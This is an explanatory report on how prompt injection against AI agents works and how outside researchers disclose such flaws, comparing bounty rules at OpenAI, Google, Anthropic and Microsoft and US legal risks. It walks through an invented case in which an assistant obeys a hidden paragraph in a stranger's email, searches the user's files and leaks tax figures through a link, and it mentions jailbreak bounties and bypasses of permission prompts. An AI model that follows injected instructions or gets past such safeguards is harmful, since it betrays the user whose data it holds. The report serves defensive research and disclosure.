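# Vulnerability disclosure and outside security research on AI agents and prompt injection

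## What is a vulnerability in an AI agent, and what is coordinated disclosure?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read data and take actions for a user, such as searching an inbox, opening files, browsing the web, running code or sending messages. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, and an instruction hidden in an email or a web page can make the agent leak its user's data or act against the user's wishes. Researchers outside the companies that build agents regularly find weaknesses of this kind. Coordinated disclosure is the practice of reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it, then publishing it after a fix or an agreed deadline. Software vendors and researchers developed the practice over about three decades, with conventional programming errors in mind.

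The word "agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, applies it to any system that uses external tools to pursue a goal for a user. This includes chat assistants with access to outside services, agents that browse the web, and coding agents that work inside a programmer's environment. Their designs differ considerably, but they all feed trusted and untrusted text to a model together.

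### Why a model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

Before each step an agent takes, the software around the model gathers the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far, and any tool results. It splits this text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and joins them into one sequence. The model then predicts what comes next, which may be a sentence for the user or a tool call that the software carries out. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes how text from sources that deserve very different degrees of trust passes through the same layers of the same network, with no hard boundary between them.

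Developers tag each part of a model's input to show whether it came from the developer, the user or a tool. They also train the model to rank these sources and to treat a tool's output as information rather than instructions. But the tags are only more input to the model's prediction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, an old website weakness in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Sending the command and the data separately fixes the problem, because the database engine can then never interpret the data as a command. Developers can't separate instructions from data this way inside a language model, because it only predicts the next token.

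In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how role tags affect a model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag from that activity. Since the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag. They then ran it on text whose style and tag disagreed, and its readings mostly followed the style, so text that sounded like a user registered as the user's even when it was tagged as a tool's output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the probe measured least confusion and 70% where it measured most. A probe needs access to a model's internals, so outsiders can run this test only on models with public weights, and the newest closed models may do better. The result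 does explain why an agent can resist every known attack and fail on a new one, since on this account it has learned to recognise familiar attacks without learning to track who is speaking.

Could more training close the gap? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a proof that it cannot do so completely. A model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and uses one lookup table for all sources, so the word "the" gets the same vector in a developer's instruction and in an attacker's email. Suppose an ideal judge sees one such representation and must guess whether it came from a trusted source, with even odds beforehand. The judge's smallest possible error rate is

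$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV}),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the trusted and untrusted representations lie: 0 if they follow the same distribution, 1 if they never overlap. Shared vocabulary makes them overlap, so the error stays above zero. The untrusted tokens also feed into the same computation that decides on tool calls, and training can cover only finitely many of the endless ways to write one message. Hence no mechanism inside the model can guarantee that its decisions about tools depend only on what untrusted text means and never on how someone has encoded it.

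An agent immune to injection must have that property, which is all the argument needs, though an agent that followed every injected order, however spelled, would have it too. The argument is weaker for the deeper layers of the network, where representations take account of context, because Pant and colleagues assume the overlap there and do not derive it. The lack of a guarantee also doesn't show how often attacks work. The proof is most useful for identifying the designs it does not cover, which process trusted and untrusted text in separate pipelines or leave the decision about tool calls to a program outside the model.

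### Injection, jailbreaks and the three conditions for theft

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recalls naming prompt injection after SQL injection and using the term to mean the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. The Frontier Model Forum divides such attacks by who delivers them. In direct injection, the user types malicious text to try to override the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker with no access to the system places instructions in content the agent reads. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening tool to approve it.

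A jailbreak is a prompt a user uses to make a model produce content its developer forbids. Jailbreaking overlaps with direct injection because the user is the attacker in both, whereas in indirect injection the user is the victim. Willison complains that developers ignore indirect injection when they confuse it with jailbreaking, because they think a chatbot's embarrassing answer is its vendor's problem, not theirs.

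The harm researchers most often demonstrate is exfiltration, which means sending private data to a place the attacker can read. Willison called the three conditions for it the lethal trifecta: the agent has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally. If any one is missing, the theft fails. The trifecta covers only theft, since an agent with no outward channel could still delete files on an attacker's orders.

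The following invented case has all three. Maria uses an assistant that can read her mail, search her files, and show working links in its answers.

| What happens | What could stop it |
|---|---|
| A stranger sends Maria an email. A paragraph in white type on a white background addresses the assistant. | The assistant opens mail only from senders Maria has approved. |
| Maria asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The software copies every message, hidden paragraph included, into the model's input. | The software marks the messages as outside data, or a classifier flags the paragraph. |
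| The model treats the paragraph as a request and calls the file-search tool, which returns Maria's tax return. | The software withholds file access while a stranger's mail is in the input, or asks Maria first. |
| The model writes the summary and adds a link to the attacker's site, with figures from the return inside the web address. | The software removes links to sites that Maria has not approved. |
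| Maria clicks, or the window fetches the link by itself to show a preview. The attacker's server logs the address, figures included. | The software blocks requests to web addresses that are not already public. |

Until the file search, the only thing that has gone wrong is that a hostile message has arrived. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes detecting an injection from showing that the attack controls the agent's response.

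The right-hand column lists two kinds of defence. Marking and classifying make the model less likely to follow the paragraph. Willison is scornful of products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, which is a failing grade in web security. With twenty independent tries against such a filter, an attacker gets at least one through about 64% of the time. The rules about files and links are enforced in ordinary code, so no wording in the email can change them. David C endorses a simple rule of this kind, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. A stranger cannot search Maria's files, so an assistant should not be able to search them while reading a stranger's email.

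Such rules have drawbacks. An assistant that reads only messages from approved senders will miss those from a new customer, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that users may click through requests for approval without reading them. The rules also depend on someone having thought of every way data could leave the system, which for Willison includes any tool that can make a web request, load an image or even display a link.

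### Flaw, incident, hazard, vulnerability

Reports about AI agents go to both safety and security teams, which use different terms. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common reporting system, collects the main ones. The broadest is *flaw*, which means any set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. A flaw can exist without an attacker and before any damage has occurred. An *incident* is a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. *Hazard* and *vulnerability* both mean a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, but safety engineers speak of hazards, while security professionals speak of vulnerabilities in the face of threats.

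Maria's assistant has a flaw from the day it ships because it combines file search, mail from strangers and live links. A security researcher would call that combination a vulnerability. The incident begins when her figures reach the attacker's log. If the assistant had sent the tax return to the wrong person by mistake, with no attacker involved, it would still have a flaw, but many security programmes would have no category for it. Vendors and researchers also disagree about which successful injections should count as vulnerabilities.

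### How software came to have disclosure norms

In November 1988, a self-spreading program written by Robert Morris, a Cornell student, infected several thousand computers. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) opened in Pittsburgh that month, at the direction of the US defence research agency DARPA, to collect reports of flaws and work with vendors on them. Some researchers came to distrust this private process. In 1993 they gained a mailing list, Bugtraq, with a policy of full disclosure, which means publishing flaws whatever the vendor does.

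Bruce Schneier, in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), made the economic case for full disclosure. He argued that vendors treat flaws as a public relations problem because the harm falls mostly on their customers. By his account, vendors ignored private reports, dismissed vague public ones as theoretical, and began to fix flaws only when researchers published complete details. Opponents answered that publication arms people who could never have found the flaw themselves, and they could point to the Slammer worm, which infected 75,000 users in minutes. According to *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*, a timeline by the security company Duo, David Litchfield demonstrated an attack on Microsoft's database server in 2002 and later suspected that his sample code had served as the template for Slammer. He came to doubt the value of publishing such code.

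The compromise was to tell the vendor about a flaw before the public. In 2000, a researcher known as rain forest puppy posted a policy to Bugtraq that gave vendors five working days to reply and encouraged publication if they didn't. That October, Hernan (2000), in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, announced that CERT/CC would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for cases such as active attacks. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still has the same rule. Many people called the arrangement "responsible disclosure" until 2010, when Microsoft began to favour "coordinated", which implies no judgement of the researcher. Usage still varies, and some people reserve "coordinated" for the version in which the vendor alone sets the date.

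Project Zero (2019), Google's bug-hunting team, writes that its members had worked under terms set by vendors for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. The team now gives vendors 90 days, allows 14 more if a patch is about to ship, and publishes the details 30 days after a timely fix. Of the 1,927 flaws it counted from February 2015 to July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and 238 within the extra 14, and 60 went public unpatched. These figures somewhat overstate how well deadlines work, because Project Zero has Google's name behind it and concedes that some vendors prioritize its reports over other people's. The policy remains in force. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed six overdue flaws on November 3, 2026, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

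At a conference in 2009, three researchers declared "No More Free Bugs", arguing that vendors were benefiting from unpaid and legally risky work. Their protest contributed to the discussion of bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws.

The non-profit MITRE Corporation launched the CVE system in 1999. It gives each publicly known vulnerability an identifier, made of a year and a serial number, so that scanners and security teams can refer to it consistently. The CVE Program's *CNA Rules v4.2.0* lists vendors, open-source projects, researchers, coordinators and bounty providers among the bodies that assign identifiers. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, which helps teams prioritize fixes. The score depends on how hard the flaw is to exploit (for instance, whether an attacker needs an account or needs a user to click something)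 and how much exploiting it would damage the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Prompt injection now has its own entry in MITRE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a catalogue of types of weakness, but only 32 recorded vulnerabilities cite it. Longpre and colleagues had earlier counted two CVEs related to machine learning. A working group has drafted guidance on when flaws in AI products should receive an identifier. According to minutes of the CVE Board, the group thinks most of the problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves.

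### Where agents strain the norms

An agent's behaviour is probabilistic, so the same malicious email may work once and fail the next time. Longpre and colleagues note that models lack the distinct exploited and non-exploited states that conventional reporting is based on. If an attack works one time in ten, an engineer who tries it five times will see no success in 59% of cases and may close a valid report. CVSS rates the complexity of an attack but has no field for the share of attempts that succeed. Most of these products also run on the vendor's servers, where versions change without notice, so when an attack stops working, a researcher may be unable to tell whether the vendor fixed the flaw or the attempts failed by chance.

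The root cause may have no complete patch. David C thinks prompt injection will probably never have the kind of fix that SQL injection has, and advises reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks instead. Willison observes that vendors usually fix a reported leak by closing the outbound route, which in Maria's case would mean her assistant stopped showing links. The model will still follow a stranger's instructions as readily as before, so the next researcher looks for another way to get data out. A 90-day deadline is therefore a poor fit, because it is designed for flaws that can be removed. Project Zero's defence of publishing unpatched flaws also fits agents badly, because it relies on the skilled work needed to turn a typical bug report into a usable attack. The team grants that attackers prefer disclosed flaws that need little further development, and an injection in plain English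 may need almost none.

Many products also share the weakness. Willison lists seventeen products and features, from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Slack and others, in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of data theft between April 2023 and June 2025. Software has had shared flaws too. When Dan Kaminsky found one in the internet's domain name system in 2008, sixteen people met at Microsoft's headquarters, and several vendors released patches on the same day that July. They had a known set of suppliers and a repair that worked. Someone who finds an injection that works on many agents has to notify each developer separately, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share such reports with competitors whose models could plausibly have the same flaw.

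## What do AI developers ask outsiders to report, and what do they pay?

A researcher whose prompt injection works on several agents has to read each developer's rules, because an attack that one company pays for may be outside another's scope (the products and kinds of flaw its programme accepts). OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft all run public bounty programmes. None of these programmes pays for a report that only shows a model writing text it should not have, but their rules on prompt injection differ. OpenAI's rules list it and set a minimum success rate, Google and Microsoft pay according to what the injected instruction achieves, and Anthropic's public rules do not mention it.

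### OpenAI

OpenAI has run a Security Bug Bounty since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. It covers conventional weaknesses in the company's products and infrastructure, which researchers report through Bugcrowd, a company that hosts bounties. Under an earlier version of the rules, OpenAI directed reports of problems with the model itself to a feedback form and reserved payment for a few cases of academic research. Prompt injection did not fit these rules well, because an agent can follow instructions in a stranger's email even when the surrounding code works as intended.

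On March 25, 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a second programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for problems that create a real risk of abuse or harm but don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. Its main category for agents is third-party prompt injection and data exfiltration. To qualify, an attacker's text must reliably hijack a victim's agent and make it take a harmful action or leak the user's sensitive information. Attacks that users type into their own sessions don't count as third-party. The behaviour must also be reproducible at least 50% of the time, which excludes less reliable attacks even though an attacker could simply repeat them.

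OpenAI also accepts two kinds of reports that don't require a prompt injection: reports that one of its agents performs a disallowed action on OpenAI's own website at scale, and reports of any other potentially harmful action if the researcher can show plausible and material harm. An assistant that mistakenly sends a tax return to the wrong person might qualify under the second category.

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* lists the products in scope, which include the Atlas browser, the coding agent Codex, the browsing agent Operator, and Connectors, which link ChatGPT to outside services. OpenAI also accepts flaws in integrations that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to email, databases and file storage. DIGIT gives unauthorised data access and actions under someone else's account as examples of the harm these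 flaws must cause. Anyone testing these integrations must follow the outside service's terms as well as OpenAI's.

The remaining categories have less to do with agents. One covers model outputs that reveal proprietary information related to the model's reasoning. Another covers weaknesses in account and platform integrity, such as ways to get around a ban or the controls on automated use. OpenAI directs reports of flaws that let someone reach data or features beyond their permissions to its Security Bug Bounty instead.

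OpenAI requires more than a successful attack. The victim accounts must be test accounts that the researcher owns, and the problem must have a clear set of recommended steps or mitigations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. OpenAI told the outlet that it "cannot reward requests for general product improvements". Because prompt injection has no complete remedy inside the model, the mitigation requirement favours reports about how data leaves ChatGPT. A report that ChatGPT sometimes obeys text in emails is close to a request for a better model, whereas a report that it can be made to fetch a particular kind of link with the user's data inside gives engineers something to block.

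For consistently reproducible, high-severity reports with clear remedies, the Safety Bug Bounty opened with a maximum of $7,500. OpenAI keeps discretion over the amount.

Jailbreaks are out of scope for OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty. OpenAI's examples are jailbreaks that make a model use rude language or return information anyone could find with a search engine. The company will consider other flaws case by case if they offer a direct path to user harm and have a discrete fix, and it sends the most serious jailbreaks to private programmes. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned one of these into the standing OpenAI Bio Bounty Program, which pays $50,000, up from $25,000, for a universal jailbreak that defeats a set challenge on biological safety. That is more than six times the Safety Bug Bounty's initial maximum for hijacking another person's agent, but researchers must first gain admission, and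 a single technique must defeat the whole challenge.

#### The November 2026 changes

The Security Bug Bounty pays far more than OpenAI's newer bounty program, and the gap widened in early November 2026. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the midpoints of the payout ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average. A critical vulnerability in a core product, such as ChatGPT, Codex or the API Platform, can now earn a base bounty of up to $30,000. An exceptional critical finding can earn a base bounty of up to $100,000, and bonuses can bring the total to $172,000.

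OpenAI had already raised the maximum award from $20,000 to $100,000 in *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025). The increase in the advertised maximum therefore comes entirely from bonuses, which can add up to 72% to the top award. For most researchers, the larger change is in the ordinary award ranges.

OpenAI now adds to its base bounties in several ways. High-quality reports earn a multiplier, because the company reasons that a reliable proof of concept (a working demonstration of the attack) helps engineers isolate the bug, see when an attacker can exploit it and judge its impact. A five-tier loyalty scheme gives larger bonuses at higher tiers, so a veteran can earn more than a newcomer for the same bug. Short campaigns offer separate bonus pools for testing newly launched features.

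OpenAI applies the new ranges to reports that were still awaiting an award. Researchers who received a bounty in the 30 days before the announcement get the difference if their combined base and loyalty awards would have been higher under the new ranges.

These increases apply to the Security Bug Bounty. The same teams triage reports to both programmes and may move a report from one to the other, depending on scope and ownership. That decision can make a large difference to what a researcher is paid for showing that an agent leaks data. Such a report fits best in the security programme if the leak depended on a broken permission check, and in the safety programme if the permission checks all worked but the model followed the wrong person's instruction.

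### Google

Google launched its AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025. It had handled many AI reports since 2023 under a programme for abuse issues, but two of its security engineering managers, Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett, said that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear", as quoted in TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

Some of the confusion came from the distinction between abuse and security. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an abuse risk as a feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. A security vulnerability is a loophole that needs a fix, but an abuse risk is often inherent in the feature, so Google keeps the feature and adds protections. Prompt injection has features of both. An assistant that reads its user's mail will also read hostile mail, and no one wants to remove the feature, but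 the resulting theft looks to the victim like any other security breach. In the new programme, a single panel reviews every report and pays the highest amount available for either category.

The programme has eight categories, two for security (S1 and S2) and six for abuse (A1 to A6). The main ones, with the highest base awards, are these:

| Category | What the attack does | Highest base award |
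|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Changes the victim's account or data, with a clear security impact | $20,000 |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | Leaks sensitive information without the user's approval | $15,000 |
| Phishing enablement | Plants persistent web code that other users see on a Google-branded site, with no warning that it is user content | $5,000 |
| Model theft | Extracts a model's parameters | $5,000 |
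| Context manipulation | Persistently alters the victim's AI environment | $5,000 |
| Access control bypass | Gets around limits on access to data | Less than $5,000 |

The other two categories are unauthorised use of server-side features and persistent denial of service. The amounts come from Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* gives the same figures for the larger awards.

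The reward also depends on the product. Google's flagship tier contains the AI features in Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications. AI Studio, the coding agent Jules and the less central Workspace applications form a standard tier, and most other AI integrations fall into a third. A report of a rogue action earns up to $20,000 for a flagship product and $15,000 for a standard one. A report of exfiltration earns up to $15,000 in either tier and $10,000 in the third. Bonuses for report quality and novelty can raise the top award from $20,000 to $30,000.

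Google pays for prompt injection when it results in a rogue action or a theft. Briefly's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* reproduces two of Google's own examples of qualifying bugs: an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and an injection that summarises someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker's account. Press accounts disagreed about whether the program covers prompt injection. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* put it outside the scope along with jailbreaks and alignment issues, while TechRadar listed it among the vulnerabilities that Google accepts.

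An injection that only changes what Gemini writes is a content issue. Google still wants reports of these, but through the feedback button inside each product, with details of the model and the context, because its managers do not think a reward programme is the right format for them. SecurityWeek's account is accurate for these injections but wrong as a general rule, and a researcher who relied on it might not have reported an attack that qualified for a $15,000 reward.

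SecurityWeek reports that Google is also changing its other bounties, restructuring rewards around complex memory-safety flaws and temporarily closing its open-source software programme to product vulnerability reports.

### Anthropic

Until May 2026, Anthropic took security reports through an unpaid disclosure programme on HackerOne, another company that hosts bounties. It then closed that programme to new reports and directed researchers to a public, paid one on the same site (Anthropic, 2026).

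Anthropic's public bounty covers only vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and code. It excludes issues with a model's content and responses, including jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which researchers can send to a separate email address. It also excludes social engineering, denial of service, dependency hijacking (tampering with outside packages that a program relies on) and attacks on other people's accounts.

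It is hard to tell from these rules whether a hijacked agent qualifies for the bounty. The model has responded badly to something it read, which suggests it is excluded. But the theft also needed code that fetched the private file and code that let the data out, and the bounty exists to find flaws in Anthropic's code.

Anthropic's notes on Claude Code, its coding agent, suggest which problems it treats as vulnerabilities. Claude Code asks for the user's permission before it runs certain commands. Anthropic accepts reports of ways around that request, but warns that it will probably close many of them as duplicates while it works on a broader fix. Claude Code also has a mode in which it accepts its own edits automatically and can change any file in its working folder. If other software on the machine then executes the altered files, Anthropic considers that the responsibility of the user who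 turned the mode on. By the same reasoning, an injection would count as a vulnerability if it got past a safeguard, but not if it only used powers the user had already granted.

Anthropic requires a report to include a working proof of concept and steps detailed enough to reproduce the problem. It may dismiss false or theoretical reports generated by automated scanners or AI. It pays only the first person to report a flaw, and it pays one bounty for all vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause.

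If that last rule were taken literally, only the first prompt injection report would ever earn a payment, because every injection has the same underlying cause, the model's inability to reliably separate data from instructions. Anthropic could reasonably treat two leaks that use different outbound routes as separate flaws, since they need different repairs, but the wording leaves that choice to the company.

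The text of Anthropic's policy specifies only two payment amounts, each a discretionary $100. Anthropic may pay one when a report leads it to describe a risk in its documentation, and the other when a third party fixes the flaw with Anthropic coordinating. The policy also treats features in beta or research preview as non-core for a month after their release. OpenAI's campaigns offer extra money for testing features at that stage, which gives researchers a reason to look at OpenAI's launches first.

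Researchers must apply to join Anthropic's separate programme for jailbreaks, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. It pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that defeats the company's Constitutional Classifiers, its filters for dangerous content. Anthropic gives participants a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a model protected by its current filters. It scores the answers they extract for detail and accuracy, and pays more for higher scores. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement. Technical vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems must be reported elsewhere, so neither of its programmes expressly invites reports of agents hijacked through a stranger's email.

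### Microsoft

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* offers $250 to $30,000 for flaws in the consumer version of its assistant. The program covers Copilot on the web, in the Edge browser, in the Windows and mobile apps, and on WhatsApp and Telegram. Researchers must test with a personal account.

These rules mention prompt injection only as an exclusion. Microsoft does not normally pay for prompt injection that has no security impact on anyone except the attacker. This implies that it does pay when the victim is someone else. OpenAI makes the same distinction between jailbreaks and indirect injection with the words "third party". Microsoft also doesn't pay for attempts to extract Copilot's hidden standing instructions, cases where the model only simulates running code, or flaws that depend on extensive or unlikely actions by the user.

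Two other exclusions could prevent a valid prompt injection report from earning an award. Microsoft may refuse an award for a pattern of vulnerability if it is already investigating broad mitigations, which could easily apply to prompt injection. It also asks researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI. When Copilot follows a hidden instruction, the researcher may have trouble showing that the fault lies in Microsoft's product rather than the underlying model.

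A report must describe the attack route, and the flaw must be reproducible on the latest version of the product. Microsoft also asks for the conversation ID, which the researcher gets by typing a short command into the chat. The ID should help when an attack works only some of the time, because engineers can find the exchange in which it worked even if it fails when they try it.

Microsoft grades each finding by type, severity and report quality. The ranges below run from the payment for a low-quality report to the payment for a high-quality one.

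| Type of flaw | Critical | Important | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection, or unsafe unpacking of untrusted data | $10,000–$30,000 | $10,000–$20,000 | $1,000–$5,000 |
| Authentication flaws, database or command injection, forged server requests | $10,000–$20,000 | $4,000–$10,000 | $500–$3,000 |
| Improper access control | $6,000–$20,000 | $2,000–$10,000 | $500–$3,000 |
| Information disclosure | $4,000–$12,000 | $2,000–$6,000 | $500–$2,000 |
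| Inference manipulation, inferential information disclosure and five kinds of web flaw | $2,000–$8,000 | $1,250–$4,000 | $250–$1,000 |

Inference manipulation, which means steering a model's responses without altering the model, most closely matches injection as a technique, and it is the lowest-paid category. Information disclosure, which describes the result of a theft, has a maximum award 50% higher. When a submission qualifies for more than one award, Microsoft pays the highest, so researchers do better to establish what leaked than to focus on how they manipulated the model.

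The programme does not cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Outlook, Teams, SharePoint and the Office applications, where companies keep their mail and documents. Microsoft ran a bounty for it from February 17 to March 18, 2026, but only for participants in an invitational hacking event. The highest award for information disclosure was $8,000, a third less than for the consumer product, and Microsoft paid nothing for flaws of moderate severity. It also excluded insecurely designed agents that users had built for themselves.

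A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot may still earn money outside the event. Microsoft considers reports that fall outside a particular bounty under its Standard Award Policy. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* describes a newer policy, "In Scope By Default", which rewards impactful research beyond the traditional programmes. Researchers have less guidance on likely awards in these cases because they cannot look up their finding in a table written for the product.

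GitHub, which Microsoft owns, has its own bounty, although both companies sell agents under the Copilot name. In July 2026, GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after receiving a large number of AI-generated reports, according to Hale (2026), *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*.

### What one exfiltration report would earn

Suppose a researcher reproduces the attack on Maria, whose assistant read a hidden paragraph in a stranger's email and leaked figures from her tax return through a link. The researcher uses test accounts for both attacker and victim, the attack works seven times in ten, and each developer's assistant can access the mail and files it needs. The report is clear, and nobody has reported the same attack before.

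At OpenAI, the attack's success rate of seven in ten passes the 50% threshold for injections. The report fits the first category of the Safety Bug Bounty, which had a maximum reward of $7,500 at launch. To get the maximum, the researcher should propose a specific remedy, such as removing links to unapproved sites. If the leak turned out to rest on a conventional flaw, such as a way past an existing link filter, OpenAI might move the report to its Security Bug Bounty, where a critical rating would raise the maximum to $30,000 before bonuses. If the attack succeeded only four times in ten, the report would not meet OpenAI's rule for injections.

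Google would treat the theft as sensitive data exfiltration and pay up to $15,000 for a report of it in Gmail, a core Workspace application. Quality and novelty bonuses could raise that to $22,500 for an outstanding report, if they scale as they do for the top award.

Microsoft's payment depends mostly on the severity of the flaw. A well-written report of an information disclosure flaw in the consumer Copilot would earn $12,000 if Microsoft rated the flaw critical, $6,000 if important and $2,000 if moderate. Since the March event ended, Microsoft has listed no payment for the same flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

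Anthropic's rules give no usable estimate of the payment. The researcher's best chance of being paid is to show that a check in the code should have stopped the file search or the outgoing link but failed. Otherwise, Anthropic could classify the episode as a matter of model responses and pay nothing.

Payments for real attacks have been much smaller than these maximums. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes how the researcher Aonan Guan used prompt injection to steal access keys and other secrets from three agents that work with GitHub Actions. GitHub Actions is a service that runs automated jobs on software projects. Anthropic paid $100 for the flaw in Claude Code Security Review, GitHub paid $500 for the one in its Copilot Agent, and Google paid an undisclosed amount for the one in its Gemini tool.

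Three awards are too few to establish a going rate, and these tools are less prominent than the companies' main assistants. Anthropic's current policy treats flaws in its GitHub Actions as non-core unless the researcher can show an effect on something more important. Still, the stolen secrets could give an attacker access to other systems, and a researcher who expected the published maximums would have been paid far less.

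| Programme | Does it cover a hijacked agent? | Evidence | Highest published award | Maria's case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Yes, by name | Works at least half the time, on the researcher's own accounts, with a clear remedy | $7,500 at launch | Up to $7,500 |
| OpenAI, Security Bug Bounty | If a conventional security flaw is the cause | A reliable proof of concept raises the award | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Up to $30,000 before bonuses if critical, more if exceptional |
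| Google, AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Yes, if the attack changes or leaks a victim's data | Quality and novelty raise the award | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Up to $15,000 before bonuses |
| Microsoft, Copilot bounty | Yes, if it harms someone other than the attacker | Latest version, conversation number, attack route | $30,000 | $2,000 to $12,000 for a high-quality report |
| Anthropic, public bounty | Unstated | Working proof of concept and full steps | No range in the policy's text | Anywhere from nothing upwards |
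| OpenAI and Anthropic, private biology programmes | No, only universal jailbreaks | Defeats a set biological challenge | $50,000 and $35,000 | Nothing |

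## Is it legal to test someone else's agent, and on what terms?

In the United States, someone who tests an agent with their own accounts and invented data, under the developer's published rules, runs little risk of prosecution. The risk grows when a test reaches another person's data, another company's service, or a product whose maker has published no rules. Many makers have published none. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 96 had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities.

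### Hacking and copyright law in the United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access one has. Companies can also sue under it. Researchers long worried that breaking a website's terms of service might by itself make their access unauthorised.

The Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, a charging policy last updated in May 2022, removes much of that worry. It directs federal prosecutors to decline a case if the evidence shows good-faith security research. The researcher's sole purpose must be to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, the work must be designed to avoid harm, and the findings must be used mainly to make products of that kind or their users safer. Looking for flaws to extort the owner does not qualify. Prosecutors also may not charge someone with exceeding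 authorised access solely for breaking the terms of a web service that anyone can join.

Prosecutors may still charge someone who enters another user's account. Code or configuration must separate the accounts, and the defendant must have known the facts that made the other account off limits. A failed safeguard can help prove that knowledge. In Maria's case, a researcher who owns both the attacker's and the victim's accounts does not cross such a boundary. If the researcher sent the same email to a stranger and received figures from a real tax return, a prosecutor could argue that the researcher had entered the stranger's account through the agent.

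The policy gives defendants no right they can enforce in court. A company can also withdraw its permission by sending a clear cease-and-desist letter. The department will then treat the researcher as unauthorised, although the instruction not to prosecute good-faith research still applies. As a legal commentary on Mondaq noted when the policy appeared, it also has no effect on civil lawsuits.

It is also unclear how much AI research the policy covers, because its definition requires "a security flaw or vulnerability". An injection that steals someone's files easily fits that definition, but a study of how often a model gives biased or dangerous answers may not. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* quotes Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the bounty host HackerOne, as saying that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all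 AI research".

Copyright law adds a separate risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets companies sue people who get around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Wilful violations for commercial advantage or private financial gain can be crimes. Good-faith security research has an exemption, but in 2026 HackerOne was still citing proposals to extend it to AI safety research.

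*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) notes that companies have used the CFAA against security researchers before. Its example from generative AI is OpenAI's allegation that The New York Times's research into its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI made the allegation while trying to have the newspaper's lawsuit against it dismissed, so the episode is weak evidence of how the company would treat someone who reports a bug.

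### Losing an account

Account suspension is the better-documented penalty. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image-generation company Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its system reproduced other people's images. Suspended users could lose hundreds of dollars in fees, and bans on their payment cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. Of the seven companies the study compared, only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had a visible appeals process.

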